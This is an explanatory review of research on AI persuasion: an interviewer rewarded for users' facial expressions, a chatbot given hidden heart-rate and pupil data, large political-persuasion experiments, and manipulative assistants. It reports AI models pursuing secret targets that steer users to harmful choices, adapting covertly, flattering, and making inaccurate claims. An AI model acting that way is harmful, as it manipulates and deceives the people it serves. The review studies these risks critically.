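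For each style, the system stores two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. Each success adds 1 to $\alpha$, and each failure adds 1 to $\beta$. The two numbers define a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. At first the curve is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible. Before each turn, the system draws one random number from each style's distribution and uses the style with the higher number.

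A turn counts as a success if the reward is at least as high as in the previous turn:

$$R_t - R_{t-1} \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha \leftarrow \alpha + 1, \qquad R_t - R_{t-1} < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \beta \leftarrow \beta + 1$$

Only the numbers for the style just used change. The first turn has nothing to compare with, so it changes neither.

Suppose the interviewer is on its tenth question. The enthusiastic style has had three successes and one failure, so $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 2$. The neutral style has had two of each, so $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 3$. The system draws 0.61 for the enthusiastic style and 0.48 for the neutral one, and therefore asks the question enthusiastically. Of the next 100 frames, the software labels 20 happy, 70 neutral and 10 sad. The reward is

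$$0.20 \times 0.76 + 0.70 \times 0 - 0.10 \times 0.63 = 0.089$$

If the previous turn's reward was 0.05, this is a success, and $\alpha$ for the enthusiastic style rises to 5, which raises the average of its curve, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, from 0.67 to 0.71.

The size of the improvement makes no difference, so a burst of laughter and a barely visible change in a few frames both add 1. If the person smiles and their face returns to neutral on the next turn, the system records a failure for that turn's style, even if the person liked the wording. The questions themselves may also cause some of the changes. Being asked about a bad habit can make anyone frown, and as Tamantini and colleagues point out, the system attributes that to the style.

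### Results of the interviews

Ten people answered the questionnaire with the adaptive interviewer, and another ten filled it in on a Google Form. The two groups did not differ significantly in how pleasant they found the experience (p = .3), how activated they felt or how in control they felt (p = .2). Tamantini and colleagues take this as a sign that the interviewer placed no extra burden on people. But with ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

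A significant difference would also have been hard to interpret, because the form had no voice or character and so the groups differed in much more than adaptation. An interviewer that chose its styles at random would have been a better comparison. People who used the adaptive version rated it 4.79 out of 5 for likability but 2.96 for speed, because it took about four seconds to reply.

The interviewer eventually favoured the enthusiastic style for three people and the neutral style for four. It did not clearly favour either style for the other three. Tamantini and colleagues conclude that the system learned how individual users respond to each style.

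### Could noise produce the same preferences?

Thompson sampling can choose one of two identical options far more often than the other. An early run of luck makes it choose one option more often, so it collects little evidence about the other. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, simulated 20,000 runs of 10,000 choices between two identical options. Across runs, the share of choices that went to a given option ranged from almost none to almost all. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) also found this instability in simulations with identical options.

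The interviewer's rule makes the problem worse, because no change counts as success. Suppose the software labels someone's face neutral in every frame of the interview. Every reward is 0, every change is 0, and every turn after the first is a success for whichever style the system happened to use. Both $\beta$ values stay at 1, and the probability of choosing the enthusiastic style next is

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{enthusiastic}}}{\alpha_{\text{enthusiastic}} + \alpha_{\text{neutral}}}$$

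This works like drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, then putting it back with another of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely next time. Every final split is equally likely, so over the 31 turns that count, a 31–0 split is as likely as 16–15.

In 22 of the 32 possible splits, one style gets at least twice as many successes as the other. The interviewer would therefore appear to find a clear preference in about 69% of people whose faces never moved. In the experiment, it appeared to find a clear preference in seven out of ten people. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Tamantini and colleagues did not use this two-to-one cutoff and real faces move enough to cause some failures. Still, uneven totals are not evidence that the system learned anything about a person.

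The best evidence that the preferences weren't random is their link with personality. People who scored higher on psychoticism, a trait that covers impulsiveness and nonconformity, tended to end up with more successes for the neutral style (correlation .70, p = .04) and fewer for the enthusiastic one (−.74, p = .02). But the researchers tested four traits against both styles without correcting for the number of tests. The two significant results are also close to being one result, because giving more turns to one style leaves fewer for the other. Even four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 by chance about 19% of the time.

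A second interview with the same people would be more informative, because a system that had found real preferences should favour the same style for each person again. Kalvit and Zeevi's work also suggests that an algorithm called UCB ("upper confidence bound") would suit this purpose better. UCB adds a bonus for options it has tried less often. When two options are identical, it ends up choosing each about equally often, so a lopsided result would be stronger evidence of a real preference.

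Tamantini and colleagues did not measure persuasion. Their interviewer was rewarded for pleasant expressions, not particular answers, and nobody tested whether the enthusiastic wording made people report more willingness to change. The sofa shop could use the same algorithm but reward sales instead. The system would then learn which style sells, and it would not need the camera for the reward. But the shop would get only one result per conversation instead of 31. A facial reward is attractive because it arrives every few seconds, even if it is a poor substitute for a sale.

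### Showing players each other's expressions

Another way to test whether software-read expressions contain useful information is to show them to people. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (Oudah and Wooders, 2026), 172 students played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 60 points if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 80 and the other got nothing. Each pair played at least 30 rounds, and after that every round had a 10% chance of being the last.

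Half of the students saw a simple cartoon face showing their partner's expression, and the other half saw no face. Software scored the partner's webcam image for several emotions on a scale from 0 to 100. The cartoon showed the strongest emotion if it scored above 60, and otherwise looked neutral.

Students who saw the cartoon cooperated more. The estimated difference was 0.47 in log-odds, which for a typical player means cooperating in about 76% of rounds instead of 67%. Most of the difference came after a defection, when players who saw the cartoon were more likely to cooperate again, whether they or their partner had defected. They also rated their partners as more forgiving. Oudah and Wooders suggest that a sad face after a defection can work as an apology.

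The result is less certain than its reported p-value (below .001) implies. The model lists 86 players, although 172 took part, so it probably treated students from the two conditions who had the same ID number as one person. Given the model's estimate of how much players differ, the standard error should be at least 0.2 instead of the reported 0.07, which would make the effect borderline. The two conditions also took place about five months apart, so students were not randomly assigned to them.

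The expressions added little to what the players already knew from the previous round. Joy on either player's face predicted cooperation when Oudah and Wooders left the previous round out of their model, but neither player's joy was a significant predictor once they included both players' previous moves. A test based on their reported fit statistics shows that adding 14 expression scores, seven for each player, to a model that already contains the previous moves does not significantly improve the fit (p ≈ .15). People who have just cooperated smile more and also tend to cooperate again, so their smiles mostly give the same information as their last move.

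A camera would therefore have done little to help an AI system that knew the moves predict what a player would do next. A sofa customer's words are a less complete record than the moves in this game, so facial expressions could add more information in a shop. Averaging a player's expressions over a round may also hide brief reactions that a better system could use.

The cartoon could still have changed behaviour even if its expressions did little to predict the next move. Players may have behaved better because they knew their own faces were being shown, or because any moving face made the game feel more personal. Consistent with this, students showed stronger expressions when the cartoon was shown. Oudah and Wooders had no control group with a sham signal, such as some other player's expressions, so the benefit may have come simply from having a face on the screen.

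## A chatbot that reads heart rate and pupil size

The negotiating robot and the virtual interviewer adapted to people's faces but did not try to change their opinions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that argued against people's views while a virtual reality headset measured their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot received these measurements in half of the conversations. In those conversations, people found it more persuasive and moved further towards its position. The experiment does not establish whether the measurements caused these differences.

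The idea is about twenty years old. In 2006, van den Broek, Schut and colleagues proposed in *Communication and Persuasion Technology* that persuasive systems could track emotions through the variability of a person's heart rate and vocal pitch.

### The experiment

Wei and colleagues recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through a university. Participants rated their agreement with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media on a scale from 1 to 7, then chose four they had a clear view on. Each participant had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, one per topic, in a plain virtual room with no animated character. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo always took the opposite side, in replies of at most two sentences. After each conversation, participants rated how persuasive the chatbot had been and rated their agreement with the statement again.

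The sensors are built into the headset, so participants could not tell from the equipment whether the chatbot was receiving data. When sensing was on, the software collected readings from when a message appeared until the participant replied. It then gave the model the person's resting averages and the standard deviations of their heart rate and each pupil's diameter, which measure how much each varied during the turn. The model also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to them without mentioning the signals. When sensing was off, the model got neither the data nor these instructions.

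Standard deviation is a crude summary of heart rate. It is the same whether the rate climbs steadily from 70 to 80 beats per minute or falls from 80 to 70, and it is zero for a constant heart rate of 100. The resting average does not help, because the model had no average for the current turn to compare it with. Pupils also respond to light, and the headset display flashed red to mark the time limit for replies. Wei and colleagues treat the numbers as ambiguous hints about a person's state and do not claim that they measure emotion.

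During the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot could receive their signals. Sensing was on in one conversation and off in the other, and the order varied. An experimenter then told them that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had two more conversations, again one with sensing on and one with it off.

### How far opinions moved

Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 with sensing on and 2.33 with it off, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). The two orders of the conditions were not equally common, but adjusting for this reduced the estimate only slightly, to 1.34.

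People can find an argument persuasive without changing their minds. One participant kept the same opinion but called the chatbot's points "quite valid". To measure attitude change, Wei and colleagues compared each person's agreement with the statement before and after the conversation. They excluded three conversations in which the person had started out neutral, because the chatbot then had no opposing side to take. The other 93 divide as follows:

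| | Moved towards the chatbot | Did not move | Moved away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing on | 25 | 16 | 6 | 47 |
| Sensing off | 12 | 28 | 6 | 46 |

The odds of moving towards the chatbot are the number of conversations in which this happened divided by the number in which it did not. The ratio of the odds with sensing on to the odds with it off is

$$\frac{25/22}{12/34} \approx \frac{1.14}{0.35} \approx 3.2$$

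Wei and colleagues got almost the same odds ratio, 3.20 (95% interval 1.50 to 6.80), from a model that allows for each participant having several conversations. Movement was only about twice as common, at 53% against 26%, even though the odds were about three times as high.

When sensing was on, opinions moved an average of 0.57 points further towards the chatbot (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). If every shift had been a single point, the counts in the table would give a difference of only about 0.27, so some people must have moved by two points or more. In such a small sample, a few of them can strongly affect the average. The interval almost reaches zero, and the method used to calculate it tends to make intervals slightly too narrow with so few participants.

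The 0.57 also covers all four conversations, including the two after the disclosure, so it does not estimate the effect of hidden sensing alone. The effect did not differ significantly between the two halves of the session (p = .20), but 24 people are too few to rule out a difference.

Some of the change in opinion probably had nothing to do with the arguments. Participants chose statements on which they held clear views, so many of their first ratings must have been near the ends of the scale, where a second rating has more room to move towards the middle than away from it. This could help explain why opinions moved towards the chatbot even with sensing off, but it would apply equally with sensing on. Each conversation also covered a new topic, which is a separate problem because someone may be easier to sway about social media than about AI ethics.

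### After people learned about the sensors

Persuasiveness ratings dropped after the disclosure. The average ratings for the four conversations, in order and adjusted for sensing, were 2.84, 3.24, 1.96 and 2.12. The chatbot's advantage with sensing on shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was no longer significant. But opinions moved about as far towards the chatbot in the second half as in the first.

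One explanation comes from the Persuasion Knowledge Model. As *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* describes it, people who recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them may resist or reinterpret it. For example, followers may question an influencer's recommendation once they know a company paid for it. Similarly, people who know a chatbot is monitoring their pulse may give it less credit for a good argument.

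But the disclosure always came halfway through, because participants could not become unaware again. By then they had spent two conversations in a headset with an opponent who never agreed with them, and they may have used up their favourite topics. Wei and colleagues checked for a gradual decline by fitting a linear trend across the four conversations and a sudden change at the midpoint. The trend was slightly upward but not significant, and the sudden drop was 1.57 points (p = .006). Steadily growing fatigue is therefore an unlikely cause, but the disclosure may not have been the only thing that changed at the midpoint. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen half of the participants at the start and leave the others unaware.

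The smaller advantage for sensing is also hard to interpret because ratings were so low by then. On a scale that starts at 1, they averaged roughly 2.2 with sensing on and 1.9 with it off, so the chatbot without sensing could not have scored much lower.

If a larger study confirmed the pattern, disclosure would look like weak protection, because it would lower people's opinion of the persuader without reducing the persuader's influence on them. Wei and colleagues cite similar findings about other kinds of disclosure. In a 2025 study by Gamage and others, labels on synthetic social media posts changed what people believed about AI's involvement but had little effect on how they engaged with the posts.

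Knowing about the sensors also did not help people notice the adaptation. One participant said afterwards, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Wei and colleagues therefore recommend a constant indicator of when a chatbot has access to bodily data and when it is using that data, and an off switch that removes both the data and the instructions to adapt. They also want companies to log which signals and instructions the model had at each turn.

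### The prompt, the numbers or the pulse

The conditions with sensing on and off differed in more than the signals. With sensing on, the model also had an extra instruction and argued in a different style. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. Conversations were 0.77 turns shorter, out of about six and a half. The length of the replies did not differ significantly.

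With sensing off, the chatbot asked a question in more than nine out of ten replies. In one conversation, it defended AI-generated art with two rhetorical questions in a row. After seven minutes of this, someone might feel that the chatbot is quizzing them and has no case of its own. If plain statements persuade better, a developer could get the same benefit without a sensor by prompting the chatbot to ask fewer questions. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the change in style raised the ratings.

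A test they ran before the main experiment helps to separate the signals from the instruction. Five people supplied 63 remarks, each paired with an elevated heart rate and the emotion the person reported. GPT-4 Turbo wrote replies with and without the signals, and with and without the instruction to use them. Four researchers who did not know which version they were reading then judged whether each reply adapted to the person's emotion. These are the shares of their 252 judgements in which they saw adaptation:

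| | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the signals | 99.6% | 2.8% |
| Without the signals | 15.1% | 7.1% |

The instruction seldom led to a visible change without the signals, and the model made no visible use of the signals without the instruction. This is some evidence against the theory that the instruction alone made the chatbot more persuasive, but it is not conclusive. The judges were looking for emotional adaptation, and the instruction alone may still have changed other things, such as the number of questions.

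The test also did not include false signals. A language model prompted to infer a state from numbers will normally come up with one and write in a matching tone, whoever the numbers belong to. The judges might have seen just as much adaptation if the numbers had come from a stranger. Since every remark came with an elevated heart rate, the test also could not show whether the model would have treated a calm person differently.

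In one of the main experiment's two conversations after the disclosure, participants believed the chatbot was reading their signals when it was not. This serves as a kind of placebo and helps separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of the adaptation. The experiment had no equivalent condition for the model, in which it received signals that did not belong to the person it was talking to.

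### Testing with another person's signals

Two experiments from other fields show why a sham-signal control is useful. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) describes a NASA experiment in which 36 people performed a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. In one group, each person's own brain waves controlled the switches. A second group got the same sequence of switches, and a third got a random sequence. The first group tracked more accurately and found the work less demanding than the other two groups. The benefit therefore depended on the real signals and did not come from switching alone.

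Wang, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback in children*, got the opposite result. Children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) tried to move a cartoon aeroplane forward using their brain waves, but for 22 of the 48 children, the plane's movement depended on a recording from another child. Of the children who received real feedback, 81% learned to change their brain waves as intended, compared with 36% in the sham group. Parents reported large improvements in both groups, 0.88 standard deviations with real feedback and 1.26 with sham feedback, so the treatment would have looked successful without the sham group. The difference in improvement between the groups was not significant, though the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

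For the persuasive chatbot, an experiment would need four versions of the model:

| Version | Told to infer a state and adapt | Signals it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | None |
| Words only | Yes, from what the person says | None |
| Sham | Yes | Another person's |
| Real | Yes | The person's own |

If $Y$ is the average movement towards the chatbot's position, the difference between the real and plain versions has three parts:

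$$Y_{\text{real}} - Y_{\text{plain}} = (Y_{\text{words}} - Y_{\text{plain}}) + (Y_{\text{sham}} - Y_{\text{words}}) + (Y_{\text{real}} - Y_{\text{sham}})$$

The first part is the effect of the instruction, the second is the effect of adding any plausible numbers, and only the third is the value of sensing the person. Wei and colleagues estimated the total, 0.57 points, and any of the three parts could account for most of it.

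The sham recordings should come from people outside the experiment. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* explains that its study of brain-wave feedback did this because replaying recordings from the real-feedback group would have meant testing that group first, and the experimenters would have known who was in which group.

Another person's signals can also provide some information about the listener. If most people are tense at the start of a debate and relax later, a stranger's pulse in the first turn will partly match the listener's. A second sham version could use the listener's own readings from a different, randomly chosen turn. If it persuaded as well as the real version, the chatbot would not be benefiting from the moment-to-moment feedback that the sensing loop depends on.

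Such an experiment would have to be much larger. The estimate of 0.57 points had a standard error of about 0.26. If half of that effect came from the real signals, an experiment comparing only the real and sham versions would need about 150 people, with four conversations each, for an 80% chance of detecting it. If only a quarter did, it would need about 600 people. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it, so the experiment could need even more people than this.

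Before recruiting anyone, researchers could take a log of old conversations and, at each turn, have the model write several replies using the person's real signals and several using a stranger's. If judges can't match the replies to the right signals more often than chance, the real signals probably didn't make the chatbot more persuasive.

GPT-4 Turbo was several generations old when the study came out in 2026. A newer model might make better use of the signals, or it might argue so well from the conversation alone that the signals add less.

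### What the body reveals about an argument's effect

How useful the real signals are depends on how much a person's body reveals about their response to an argument. Spelt, Westerink and colleagues (2022) argue in *Physiology-based personalization of persuasive technology* that bodily measurements could help persuasive systems adapt to their users. The experimental evidence, some of it from the same group, is less encouraging.

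Spelt and colleagues (2019), in *Psychophysiological Measures of Reactance to Persuasive Messages Advocating Limited Meat Consumption*, studied reactance, the urge to reject a message that feels like a threat to one's freedom. They showed frequent meat eaters a three-minute video that either pressed them to become vegetarian or emphasised that the choice was theirs. Electrodes recorded each person's heartbeat and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The forceful version made people angrier and more likely to feel that it threatened their freedom, but bodily reactions did not differ significantly between the two groups. Neither version changed attitudes or intentions, so the study could look for signs of resistance but not of successful persuasion.

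The bodily reactions alone did not significantly predict how much reactance a person reported. Among the 56 people, whether they had said a week earlier that they intended to eat less meat explained 11.2% of the variance in reactance. Adding two heart measures raised this to 20.1%, but even two meaningless measures would add about 3 percentage points on average in a sample this size. A standard test based on the reported figures gives p ≈ .06 for the two measures together, without correcting for the researchers having picked them from a set of five.

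The direction of the effects was also puzzling. People whose hearts sped up reported less reactance, and so did people whose heartbeats became more irregular, although a faster heart rate usually indicates arousal and more irregular heartbeats usually indicate relaxation. If these estimates are right, a chatbot that softened its tone whenever someone's pulse rose would be doing so for the people who felt the least reactance. Measuring irregularity requires the exact time between heartbeats, which the headset in the chatbot experiment could not provide because it reported heart rate only once a second.

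Bodily signals also don't seem to show which kind of argument is working. *Psychophysiological Reactions to Persuasive Messages Deploying Persuasion Principles* found that people's bodies reacted differently during persuasion than at rest, but it found no distinct pattern for any particular persuasion principle. People who were less susceptible to persuasion overall tended to have stronger reactions in their skin and in the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth.

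Studies of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding or meeting conflicting ideas, have also had mixed results. In *The psychophysiological correlates of cognitive dissonance*, Ploger, Dunaway and colleagues (2021) found only weak evidence of dissonance in the skin conductance of people who encountered messages they disagreed with, and no evidence in heart-rate variability that people resolved it. In Croyle and Cooper (1983), *Dissonance Arousal*, people who freely chose to write essays against their own views had more bursts of skin conductance than other participants. Their attitudes did not change, however, so a chatbot that took those bursts as a sign of successful persuasion would have been wrong. The same procedure had changed attitudes in an earlier experiment without the recording equipment.

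*Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* reports a more promising finding, that people's bodily reactions during key parts of a story were related to whether they later gave to charity. The researchers point out that someone would still have to test whether changing those reactions increases giving. A chatbot needs evidence from that kind of test because it has to choose what to say next, not just predict the outcome.

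None of these findings concern pupils, which may be more useful. Prinzel and colleagues list pupil diameter among the measures that respond to mental workload, so a chatbot might use it to tell when someone is thinking hard. But the person could be reconsidering their opinion or preparing a rebuttal, and their pupils might look the same either way.

In *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) group the ways people resist into avoiding the message, contesting it, processing it in a biased way and what they call empowerment. They trace these to three motives: a threat to freedom, reluctance to change and fear of deception. Any of these motives could come with a fast pulse, so a heart monitor, like the sofa shop's hesitation score, could at best detect resistance, but not the reason for it.

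## Large experiments on AI persuasion without sensors

Chatbots that receive only typed text change people's minds, and researchers have measured this in experiments with more than a thousand times as many people as the heart-rate study. In some of these experiments, one group's chatbot also received personal information about its users. Comparing that group with the others provides the closest large-scale evidence on whether a persuader benefits from knowing more about its listener.

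### What makes a text chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments covering 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number of participants at more than 42,000.

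Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then chatted with a model that argued for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards the participants rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared their average rating with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The difference, in percentage points, is the persuasive effect. These are the gains from changing one thing about the chatbot:

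| Change | Gain | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to freely available models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Reward model added to leading commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Post-training, the training a model receives after learning from its main body of text, made the largest difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.50 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint that a small model that can run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9 with the reward model, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

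The most persuasive chatbots used many facts. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight strategies the researchers tried, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than facts.

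When the newer GPT-4o was told to use evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive. Still, such a conversation is hard to classify as fair persuasion. A person could assess the reasons in principle, but few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes.

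A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, and by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI. The AI's lead over the debaters who had practised disappeared when the researchers restricted it to the debaters' length and speed, with replies of about 51 words sent after about a minute and a half. Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from delivering a lot of material quickly, which requires no information about how the listener feels.

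### A feedback loop made of words

The reward model in the 2025 experiments works much like the sensing loop, but it uses the person's typed replies instead of a camera. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a chatbot reply would change the person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

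Using a reward model to choose replies raised the effect by 2.32 points for the freely available models. This gain doesn't measure the value of reacting to the person, because the reward model may have picked replies that would have worked better on anyone. For example, the replies it chose contained slightly more factual claims. The gain was much smaller for the commercial models, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

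Comparing conversations with single messages gives a rough idea of how much a chatbot gains by reacting to someone's words. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them by 6.1. The gap for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* likewise found interactive formats more persuasive than single messages. A conversation lets the chatbot answer objections but also gives it room for more facts, so answering objections probably accounts for only part of the 3-to-4-point gap.

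### Does knowing the person help?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues personalised the chatbots in several ways. Some received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Others were trained using these and nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and political party. The average gain from personalisation was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method gained more than 1 point in any experiment.

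The best-known evidence for a larger effect comes from a 2025 study by Salvi and others, in which GPT-4 debated people after receiving demographic facts about them. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that GPT-4 out-persuaded human debaters in roughly two-thirds of trials, while *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the result as 81.2% higher odds. The two figures are equivalent, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64%. They do not mean that GPT-4 moved opinions 81% further.

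The comparison with humans also mixes the effect of the personal facts with any debating skill GPT-4 has without them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues isolated the effect of personal information by comparing chatbots that had it with chatbots that didn't. This difference in design could explain much of the apparent disagreement.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) compared a standard chatbot with a personalised one in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. Of the 266 participants, some only read a statement opposing their view, while others debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. The personalised version was given the participant's background, personality and views. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points after the statement, 0.87 after the standard debate and 0.93 after the personalised one.

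The evidence that personalisation amplified the change is weak, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that it did. Neither debate differed significantly from reading the statement. The gap between the two chatbots was 0.06 points, with a standard error of about 0.19. The measure counts movement in either direction, so someone who became more opposed to the chatbot's position would also have raised the average.

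The chatbots changed position more than the people did, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one. This is a risk for anyone building a system that senses emotions in order to persuade, because a model instructed to adapt to a frowning customer may start agreeing with the customer.

In the two donation studies in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently raised less money than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of the two studies. A sensor that often misreads people could therefore make a chatbot less persuasive than it would be without the sensor.

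A stranger's signals could do the same, so an experiment that uses them as sham signals also needs the words-only version of the chatbot to show whether real signals help.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

A chatbot can also steer people towards bad options. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about shopping or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A shopper looking for a fitness tracker, for instance, could choose one that met their needs, one that cost too much, one with a hidden subscription or one that didn't exist.

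Participants rated the options, discussed them with a GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral assistant had instructions to help. A manipulative one had a secret target, earning 100 points if the person chose a particular harmful option and nothing if they chose the good one. A third version had the same target and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency. These are the shares of decisions in which people switched to a harmful option:

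| Assistant | Shopping | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives the neutral assistant's figure for shopping as 35.8%, but the gap is large with either figure. People also switched to the good option much less often with the manipulative assistants, in about 5% of shopping decisions, compared with 32% for the neutral one.

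The list of tactics made no significant difference to how many people switched, but it may have made the manipulation easier to detect. In the shopping group, 29% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked when their manipulative assistant had the list, compared with 13% when it did not. Once an assistant has a harmful goal and a trusting user, extra techniques such as emotion sensing may add little.

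The experiment can't settle that, because the manipulative assistants also had instructions to work out the person's emotions from the conversation. It doesn't measure the effect of personalisation either, because all three assistants, including the neutral one, were given the person's personality traits. People may also give in more easily when the money is imaginary and the products have no brand names.

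AI can substantially shift people's product choices even without a camera. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people picked one of five books. Across the five conditions, the share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61%, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

### Emotional style and donations

A sensing loop could be used to choose an emotional tone, so it matters whether tone changes what people do. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with a chatbot that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational style. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

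The pessimistic versions made people feel worse and seemed less trustworthy and competent. Yet people gave them slightly more money, a borderline significant difference (p = .05). Across all eight versions, donations did not differ significantly (p = .07).

Genç and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more donated more. However, the optimistic chatbot raised no more money, and possibly less. A designer who tried to raise trust, and therefore donations, by using a camera to find the tone that makes people look happiest would have favoured that chatbot in this experiment.

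The evidence from the group's earlier charity study is less clear. Genç and colleagues say in one place that it found an optimistic tone made people more inclined to donate, and in another that it found tone affected trust but not donations. Wei and colleagues summarise the two studies as finding changes in trust and empathy but no consistent change in donations.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But these results compare an AI conversation with something else, so they do not show that a better-chosen emotional tone would add to the effect.

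### Voice, video and text

A shop that wants to analyse customers' tone of voice may have to replace its text chatbot with a spoken one. Few researchers have compared how persuasive the two are. OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was in 2024, but it has since retired the model.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, ran an experiment with 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. When the model was told to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points in that direction on a scale from 0 to 10, relative to people who only recorded their own views. When it maintained that feminism had gone too far, they moved 0.38 points the other way. This shows that spoken conversations can change opinions, but the experiment had no text version, so it can't show whether speech makes the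 model more or less persuasive.

In most conversations in the voice study, the model flattered people or avoided challenging them. People rated the model as more persuasive when it did this, but their opinions moved no further. The researchers did not assign this behavior at random, so the finding is only a correlation. It is still a reason to distrust persuasiveness ratings as evidence that a system that adapts to people's moods changes their opinions.

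*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes both text and audio conversations that changed people's beliefs. Only 24 people had the audio version, and they could also read a transcript on screen, so the results do not show which format works better.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared text chatbots with campaign videos in a sample of 19,145 people, and the chatbots were more persuasive. But the videos lasted under a minute and couldn't respond to viewers, so the study didn't test whether seeing a face makes the same conversation more persuasive.

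The debating experiment helps to estimate how much persuasiveness an AI would lose by speaking instead of writing. In text, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, which would take about two minutes to say aloud. When the researchers limited it to short, slow replies, it lost 4.2 points. A spoken assistant would probably also lose some persuasiveness because it would have time to present fewer facts, and its ability to hear hesitation would have to make up for that. A shop could avoid the problem by keeping the text chat and adding a webcam.

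### Scale points and percentage points

There are several reasons not to compare these results directly with those of the heart-rate experiment. In that experiment, sensing moved opinions 0.57 points further on a scale from 1 to 7, which is 9.5% of the scale's six-point range. Personalisation moved opinions by 0.43% of a 100-point scale, so a direct comparison would make sensing look more than twenty times as powerful.

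The small study's estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from 1% to 18% of the scale when converted in the same way. One step on a seven-point scale is also almost 17 percentage points, so a person whose opinion has shifted slightly must report either no change or a large one. These rounding errors average out over thousands of people but may not over 24.

The two groups also differed in their initial opinions. In the heart-rate experiment, the chatbot always opposed a view that the person had identified as clear, while the political experiments included people who already agreed with the chatbot. This difference affects the size of the result. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, but by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

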